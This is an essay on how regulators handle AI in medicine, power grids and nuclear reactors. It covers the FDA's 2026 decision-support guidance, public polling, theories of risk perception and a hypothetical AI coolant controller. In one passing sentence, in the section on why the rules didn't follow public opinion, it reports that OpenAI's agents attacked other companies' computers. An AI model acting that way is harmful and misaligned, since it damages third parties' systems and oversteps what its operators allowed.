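The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device. A 2016 law exempts software that helps health professionals make decisions if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must use recognised medical information, support a professional's judgement rather than replace it, and let the professional check the basis for its advice. Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain how the agency now applies these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*.

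Since 2022, the FDA had interpreted the third condition as requiring exempt software to offer a list of options. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) reports complaints that this forced developers to invent alternatives even when medical guidelines supported one best treatment. On 6 January 2026, the agency said it would not enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

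| Software for health professionals | Does the FDA intend to enforce device rules? |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking and similar information | No |
| Predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours | Yes |
| Recommends an antibiotic based on symptoms and medical history | No |
| Estimates the risk of death in the year after a lung transplant | No |
| Drafts a report from a radiologist's own findings | No |
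| Analyses the scan itself | Yes |
| Detects sepsis and sounds an alarm | Yes |

These distinctions have little to do with how frightening an illness is. The FDA does not regulate some software that estimates a patient's chance of dying after a transplant, but it does regulate software that chooses the care for back pain after an injury. The agency reasons that people rely too readily on automated advice, especially when they have no time to check it. This expert concern about human error is one reason the sepsis alarm is still regulated. Software that reads mammograms is still regulated simply because it analyses medical images, which the exemption doesn't cover.

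The decision to loosen the rules at all had more to do with politics. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) quote the FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, as saying the changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". They note that the agency did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Adapts with the Times on Digital Health* (2026) adds that Makary spoke of attracting investment in AI and promised a new framework for regulating the technology.

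### What the public wanted

Only one of the recent changes made the rules stricter, and it concerns AI's electricity use rather than AI that helps to run infrastructure.

| Area | Change in 2025–2026 | Main stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI in European grids and medical devices | Postponed, with a narrower definition | Late standards, costs, competitiveness |
| AI in large American reactors | No new rules | Existing rules generally sufficient |
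| American microreactors | Proposed loosening, including autonomous operation | Lower hazard, savings, speed |
| AI in North American grid control rooms | No binding AI rules | Benefits for reliability |
| Data centres as grid customers | Tightening under way | Sudden changes in demand |
| American software that advises doctors | Loosened for some uses | Innovation, unnecessary regulation |

Quinnipiac University's September 2026 poll found that 86 per cent of Americans backed independent safety standards for AI companies and 91 per cent thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down.

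The gap between these answers and the rules is real but hard to measure. The poll asked about AI companies in general, and someone who wants standards for OpenAI may have no objection to a program that recommends an antibiotic. The poll also surveyed Americans, who can't vote on European law. The EU has postponed rules rather than repealed them. If it keeps to its new dates, its rules for AI in grids and medical devices will be stricter in late 2028 than they were before the AI Act.

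### Why the rules didn't follow

A likely reason is that few voters notice the decisions. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in 2011 that business usually gets its way on technical questions that the public ignores, but loses much of this advantage once an issue becomes prominent. Hardly any voters have heard of the FDA's policy on single recommendations. Europe's new ban on fake intimate images fits his point about prominent issues, because the subject is easy to understand and defending such images would be politically damaging.

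Industry influence is also a plausible explanation. Developers had objected to the FDA's 2022 policy, and in 2026 they got much of what they wanted. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the critics included the current chairman of the Senate's health committee. The critics argued that the agency had added conditions that weren't in the law, and a regulator might change its policy because a complaint was correct. The National Law Review connects the change to the Trump administration's promise to deregulate AI, which would have favoured the change even without much lobbying.

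Officials speak more openly about their worries over international competition. The European Commission cited competitiveness, and President Trump opposed slowing AI development because of China. But such statements show which arguments politicians think will persuade people, and these may not be their real reasons.

Expert judgement explains some decisions better than any of these. The NRC's staff reached their conclusion about existing rules in 2024, before the president ordered faster licensing, and NERC acted on data centres after seeing how they behaved during faults. But expert judgement is a poor explanation for the timing of the FDA's announcement, which came from political appointees, or of the president's order to license reactors faster.

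The polls can't show that public demand had no effect, because laws and rules take time to change. The FDA published its guidance eight months before Quinnipiac's September poll, and the EU adopted its delay before the news that OpenAI's agents had attacked other companies' computers. A fair test of whether those events affected regulation would use rules from 2027 and later.

Regulation can also shape public opinion. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat, because people tend to want more government action when they are getting less of it. If loosening the rules makes people want more regulation, demand will be highest when the rules are weakest, even if politicians respond to it later.

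Past dread may still restrict AI in reactors through old rules. American regulations allow only licensed operators to manipulate a power reactor's controls, and safety software has to pass demanding checks whether or not it contains AI. A company that wanted a learned model to move the control rods at a large plant would face both requirements. Regulators could decline to write new rules for AI in 2024 partly because existing ones, some of them written when alarm about nuclear power was greatest, were already so strict.

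## What should safety governance do with public dread?

In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency compared the health risks that worried the public with those that worried its experts. The public's top five included radioactive waste and radiation from nuclear accidents, which the experts didn't rank at all. Indoor radon and indoor air pollution came last on the public's list, but the experts rated both as high risks. *The Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2001) reports that the agency's policies and budget seemed to follow the public's worries rather than its experts' ranking.

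A government can treat that pattern as a mistake to correct or as a democratic choice to respect. Sunstein, Slovic and the Yale law professor Dan Kahan have given different answers, and a hypothetical proposal shows how their answers apply to AI.

Suppose a utility wants a learned model to control coolant flow in a large reactor. Coolant, usually water, carries heat away from the fuel, which can melt if too little coolant flows. The model would adjust the pumps every five seconds to reduce wear and prevent unplanned shutdowns. A separate, conventional protection system would shut the reactor down if the flow left a fixed range. The engineers' best estimate is that the yearly chance of core damage would fall from 10 in a million to 8 in a million, but they can't rule out a figure as low as 2 or as high as 50. Most people living nearby oppose the plan.

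### Correcting mistakes

Sunstein would start with the statistics. He argues that people judge risks badly because vivid examples come to mind too easily, and because they often notice a hazard without noticing what they would lose by removing it. In an example he takes from the social scientist Howard Margolis, parents in New York demanded the removal of asbestos from schools, although experts thought the risk was small. When the work closed the schools for weeks, the parents turned against it.

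In a 2005 book, Sunstein proposed giving more authority to experts who are insulated from politics and use cost-benefit analysis. The best argument for this is that somebody has to count the benefits that frightened people overlook. People living near a reactor may picture a meltdown that an AI causes but not one that it prevents, and an analyst would count both.

Sunstein wants officials to respond "to people's values, not to their errors". He accepts that especially painful deaths and risks that are hard to avoid deserve extra weight, and that a regulator needs public confidence to work well.

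The main weakness of this approach is that experts can be biased or ignorant too. Sunstein himself describes a survey in which toxicologists employed by industry were far more optimistic about chemicals than those in government or universities. In the coolant case, the best estimate favours the AI, but at the top of the engineers' range, the AI would make a damaged core five times as likely. A cost-benefit analysis can't supply the missing operating record, so neighbours who object that nobody knows how safe the AI is would be right.

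### Respecting values

Slovic thinks the public's idea of risk is richer than the experts' and "reflects legitimate concerns" that expert assessments usually leave out, such as whether a risk is voluntary, fairly shared or potentially catastrophic. For the reactor, this means finding out what the neighbours object to. Some may think hackers could take over the pumps, a factual claim that engineers can investigate. Others may object that the company keeps the savings while they bear the risk. A share of the savings might resolve that complaint, but better safety figures wouldn't.

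Sunstein doubts that such values explain most of the gap between experts and the public. He points out that the researchers supplied the rating scales, so people didn't raise these concerns themselves. In one list of 90 hazards, smoking ranked 9th and marijuana 85th, a difference that fairness and consent don't easily explain. Saying people fear what they "dread" may also be little more than saying they fear it. Sunstein suggests checking whether people's judgements of risk follow their estimates of deaths.

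Slovic and his colleagues had published a partial answer in 1979. Members of the League of Women Voters estimated that nuclear power caused the fewest deaths of 30 hazards in a typical year, yet rated it the riskiest. When asked about a particularly disastrous year, more than a quarter of respondents guessed that nuclear power would kill 100,000 people or more. Their fear seems to have combined a value, that catastrophes matter more than scattered deaths, with a belief about how large a catastrophe could be. A regulator can respect that value while disputing estimates of how many people a catastrophe could kill.

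### Cultural loyalty

Kahan's theory is that people tend to see risks in ways that fit their picture of a good society. Someone who admires private enterprise will tend to find nuclear power safe, while someone who blames industry for inequality will tend to find it dangerous. *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2005) argues that this theory, unlike Sunstein's, explains why members of the public disagree with each other and why experts do too.

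A later experiment by Kahan and colleagues suggests that facts may not settle such disagreements. About 1,100 Americans interpreted a small table of results. People who were good with numbers usually read the table correctly when it was about a skin cream. When the same figures were about a gun ban, they were much more likely to read them correctly if the correct answer suited their politics, and the most numerate people were the most divided. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016) traces this work back to the argument with Sunstein. Attempts to replicate the result have had mixed success.

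Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, replied that cultural cognition is a product of people's limited rationality rather than an alternative to it, as when people pick up mistaken beliefs from those around them. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that a commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing culturally shaped perceptions of risk. Another objection is that the effect is small. Sjöberg found in European surveys that measures of cultural outlook explained only about 5 to 10 per cent of the variation in perceived risk.

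Kahan's theory implies that public acceptance of the reactor's AI depends partly on who presents the figures and on what accepting the AI would suggest about a person. If supporters present the AI as a victory over timid environmentalists, environmentalists will have a reason to oppose it whatever the accident rate. A panel that included engineers, the plant's union and a local environmental group could present the same estimate with less risk of provoking that opposition. Most Democrats and Republicans still agree that AI should stay under human control, so there may be time to keep the question from becoming partisan.

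Kahan also defended his opponent in a blog post, *secret ambition of cass sunstein* (2005), suggesting that cost-benefit analysis might be valuable because it helps people avoid cultural conflict. A hearing about pump wear will probably be calmer than one about whether machines should rule over people. But if the neighbours' real concern is control, the calmer hearing won't address it.

### Losing trust faster than gaining it

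The neighbours can't test the model themselves, so a lot depends on whether they trust the people who can. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) asked 103 students how much each of 45 invented news items about a nuclear plant would raise or lower their trust in its managers. Bad news, such as an accident at a plant in another state, lowered trust a lot, while good news, such as a year without safety problems, raised it only a little. The only good news that raised trust a lot was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists had received the legal power to shut the plant down.

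This asymmetry can be rational, because an accident can provide more information about an operator than a year without one. Suppose a good operator has a 1 per cent chance of an accident each year and a bad one has a 5 per cent chance. Someone who initially thinks an operator is equally likely to be good or bad should be 51 per cent confident that it is good after a year without an accident, but only 17 per cent confident after an accident.

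Later studies support this explanation. White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, reanalysed Slovic's data and found less asymmetry for general policies than for specific events. In their own study of the drug industry, good policies affected trust more than bad ones did. In an experiment in *Learning to Trust* (2026), people's trust in an overconfident AI changed more after a wrong answer than after a right one (learning rates of 0.46 and 0.29). With an underconfident AI, right answers had the larger effect (0.51, compared with 0.14 for wrong ones).

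People's existing opinions also affect how they respond to news about a technology. *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004), a British survey of 396 people about genetically modified food, found that people with firm views interpreted news to fit them. Among people with views in the middle, bad news still had more effect than good news. *New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) found that people who distrusted the nuclear industry stayed more distrustful than others after both good and bad news. Few people can have firm views about AI in reactors yet, so an early accident could do unusual damage to trust.

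In theory, a long record of success can outweigh occasional failures. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) reports a simulation in which each failure counted 1.5 times as much as a success. When the robot was 90 per cent reliable, the total loss of trust was only 13 per cent of the total gain. But the simulated people observed every success, whereas the public does not, because newspapers don't report the normal operation of a nuclear plant.

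### How much safer must a machine be?

People tend to demand more safety from machines than from humans, and the best evidence comes from self-driving cars. In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent surveyed about 1,050 people in China and South Korea, asking some about human drivers and others about self-driving cars. Each person saw a series of death rates, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and said whether each was acceptable. For equal shares of the two groups to accept the risk, self-driving cars had to be, on average, 4.7 times as safe as human drivers in China and 5.5 times as safe in South Korea.

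These answers are a poor guide to what people will tolerate. Half of the South Korean respondents would accept human driving only if it killed no more than about 1 person in 100,000 a year. The actual rate was 8.5, and South Koreans continued to drive. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019), which first analysed the Chinese answers on deaths, found that half of the respondents hoped for self-driving cars with about a hundredth of the current traffic risk.

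Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked 1,745 Americans how safe a ride-sharing car would have to be before they would ride in it. Only 11 per cent would ride in a self-driving car that was 10 per cent safer than the average driver. One reason is that people overrate their own driving. The typical respondent thought 66 per cent of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and those who rated themselves more highly demanded safer cars. Many people also set high standards for human drivers. Respondents were reliably more willing to ride with a human than in a self-driving car only at the two highest safety levels, 75 and 90 per cent better than average.

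Low trust seems to be a bigger reason for these demands than dread. Liu and colleagues asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi with average safety, driven by either a person or a computer. Lower trust in the computer explained why students found its risk less acceptable, while fear and dread did not. In another of their studies, both lower trust and stronger negative feelings helped explain why people were less willing to ride in the car. If this holds for reactors, giving people reasons for trust would increase acceptance of the risk more than calming them would.

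A regulator can't simply apply a factor of four or five to infrastructure. The public doesn't think it could run a reactor better than the staff, so people overrating their own skill can't raise the standard there. *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) surveyed Americans in 2018 and 2020 and found that people who already let others drive them, through ride-sharing apps, were more positive about self-driving cars. The public already leaves reactors to other people, which might make AI there easier to accept. But people could also be stricter about reactors, because neighbours can't opt out the way a passenger can refuse a ride, and a bad enough accident could force all of them to leave.

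Waiting for a much safer machine has a cost:

lives lost per year of waiting = current deaths per year × share that the new system would prevent

About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, so each year of delay in introducing a system that would prevent a tenth of those deaths means about 4,000 more deaths. A 2017 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, estimated that introducing self-driving cars once they were 10 per cent safer than human drivers, rather than waiting until they were nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. Liu and colleagues warn that early crashes could frighten people away from the cars and undo some of this benefit.

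The calculation looks very different for reactors. At the world's past rate of large radioactive releases, America's 94 reactors would have one about every 106 years. If each release killed 10,000 people, the average would be 94 deaths a year, and preventing a tenth of them would save about nine lives a year. A few more years of testing would therefore lead to few extra deaths, unless the delay kept coal plants running. Delay would do more harm in hospitals, as it would on the roads, because hospital mistakes already harm many people.

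### Figures and hearings

Fischhoff observed in 1995 that industries with a risk problem tend to go through the same stages as earlier ones. They first try to get the risk numbers right, then tell people the numbers, then explain them, and only much later make the public a partner. But in the 2019 electricity experiment, death statistics didn't stop the word "nuclear" from putting people off.

Balanced messages may help. In two British experiments described by The Communication Initiative, John Kerr and colleagues compared persuasive messages with balanced ones that explained risks, benefits and uncertainties. People found the balanced message about nuclear power more trustworthy, but the persuasive one won more votes for new plants. A utility that wants quick approval therefore has an incentive to persuade, even if a balanced message would make people more likely to believe the utility after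 an accident.

The evidence for public participation is promising but selective. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Understanding the Societal Challenges Facing Nuclear Power* (2022), the social scientist Seth Tuler said that marketing often hardens opposition. He described disputes over destroying chemical weapons, cleaning up a nuclear weapons site and building a wind farm in which project leaders reached wider agreement after they acknowledged problems and considered alternatives. These cases all ended well, so they can't show how often participation fails. When another participant asked for an example of a community that had actively chosen its own energy technology, nobody could give one.

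In Sweden, test drilling for a nuclear waste repository met protests in the 1980s, and the waste company later looked for towns that were willing to take part. Municipalities had a veto, and in 2020 the council of Östhammar voted to accept a repository. The town already had a nuclear plant nearby, so its consent is weaker evidence that places without one would agree.

Sunstein worries that participation could increase fear, and a badly run hearing might do so. Sandman, Miller and colleagues (1993), in *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk*, gave people invented news stories about public meetings. Readers saw more risk when the story described a meeting full of distrust and controversy, even though the information about the risk was the same. For the coolant proposal, a hearing would be most useful before the utility signs a contract, while the neighbours can still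 change the design.

### Inspectors and bad news

Independent evaluation can improve safety, but much depends on who pays the evaluator. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own pollution auditor, and many auditors falsely reported that emissions were just under the legal limit. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some readings. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant that broke the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

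AI evaluation has sometimes fallen short of that standard. METR's critical review of Anthropic's risk report was useful, but Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Brennan (2026) argues in *Nuclear Power* that even when audits make an institution more trustworthy, they may not make people trust it, partly because complicated procedures can obscure who is responsible.

Prompt disclosure of incidents creates a dilemma for companies, because admitting a failure damages trust. *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations* (Conchie and Burns, 2008), a survey experiment with 393 student nurses, found that open communication about risks at work was important in building trust in the people who managed those risks. It also found support for the asymmetry principle, which holds that trust is easier to lose than to gain.

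Concealment can be much worse. In December 1995, sodium coolant leaked and caught fire at Monju, an experimental Japanese reactor. The leak injured nobody and released no radiation outside the plant, but the operator hid some video of the damage. After the cover-up came out, public anger and legal challenges helped keep the reactor shut until 2010.

Disclosing mistakes to other engineers may matter more for safety than disclosing them to the public. Since 1976, American pilots and other aviation staff have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which passes on the lessons without naming the people who reported them. A similar system for AI could collect near misses that staff would hesitate to admit in public. It wouldn't replace public reports of serious incidents, because neighbours have no reason to trust a record they can't see.

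### From advice to control

Staged deployment would test the coolant model before it controlled any pumps. At first the model would only record what it would have done, while the existing controls ran the plant. It could then recommend actions to operators, and later control the pumps within narrow limits. Those limits would widen only if the model met targets set in advance.

Insulin pumps developed in roughly this way. A pump approved in the United States in 2013 could stop the insulin when a patient's blood sugar fell too low. One approved in 2016 could also adjust the background dose, but patients still had to enter their meals. In a 2019 trial with 168 people, those using a later automated system went from spending 61 per cent of their time in the healthy range to 71 per cent, while the other group didn't improve. These pumps mostly use equations written by engineers, so their success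 is stronger evidence for automating in stages than for using learned models.

An advisory stage can also give false confidence. At one recommendation every five seconds, the coolant model would make 30,000 in less than two days. If none was dangerous, the rule of three would suggest that fewer than 1 in 10,000 recommendations are dangerous. But the recommendations would be nearly identical, and two calm days would provide almost no evidence of how the model would respond to a burst pipe.

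The model would also be tested only under conditions that the existing controls produce. Once it controlled the plant, it might let the coolant get slightly warmer each hour until the plant reached a state that had never occurred in testing. Simulators can cover some of these states, including rare accidents, but only as well as engineers understand them. No study seems to have directly tested whether staged deployment makes the public trust AI in infrastructure.

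### A human with real authority

People living near a reactor might accept an AI controlling it if an operator had to approve everything the AI did. If the AI made one adjustment every five seconds, the operator would have to approve more than 17,000 a day. Nobody could examine them all, so the operator's approval would reassure the public without making the reactor safer.

Even a person with time to think can defer too much to AI. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions they were told came from AI. The most experienced were right 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent. This kind of human check catches fewer mistakes than patients probably assume.

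Human authority can also make an accident worse. At Three Mile Island, the emergency system was supplying water correctly until the operators cut it back. Giving people the final say over coolant therefore improves safety only if their instruments and training help them recognise when the machine is wrong.

A stop button needs careful design too. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, at first about 6 or 7 per cent of full power, so the pumps have to keep running. When the AI is switched off, a conventional controller that works without it must take over the pumps. Operators could practise that handover regularly, decide when the model may run and set its limits, since humans have time to do these tasks properly. A citizens' board like the one in Slovic's study could suspend the AI after a worrying report, though it couldn't respond to a burst pipe.

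### Dreaded systems and dull ones

Governments can block a safer system because people dread it, or neglect a dangerous one because it is dull. A sepsis warning tool from Epic, an American health records company, shows how the second mistake can happen. Hundreds of hospitals were using the tool, and there had been no public alarm to prompt a test. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported that, across about 38,000 hospital stays, it missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis yet raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. Doctors caught many of the missed cases themselves, and Epic disputed the results.

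The same tools don't work equally well against both mistakes.

| Tool | When a safer system is dreaded | When a dangerous system is dull |
|---|---|---|
| Figures | Can show the harm done by the present system | Help only if somebody has collected them |
| Public participation | Can reveal which terms would make the system acceptable | Weak, because few people take part |
| Independent evaluation | Gives people a source other than the seller | Strong, because it doesn't depend on public concern |
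| Incident disclosure | May increase fear at first | Strong, especially if it covers near misses |
| Staged deployment | Produces evidence that could justify lifting a ban | Useful if routine tools need trials too |
| Human authority | Reassures people, and helps if the human can act | Can hide faults that staff quietly correct |

On the present evidence, a regulator could reasonably refuse to let the coolant model control the pumps but allow it to run alongside the existing controls. The regulator should say what results would change the decision and set a date to review them. Otherwise a temporary refusal could block a safer system for decades because nobody wants to reopen a frightening subject.

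The regulator should also look at AI that nobody fears or has complained about. A document assistant at the same plant might summarise a pump maintenance procedure and leave out a step. Inspectors could check a random sample of its answers against the original documents every month at little cost.
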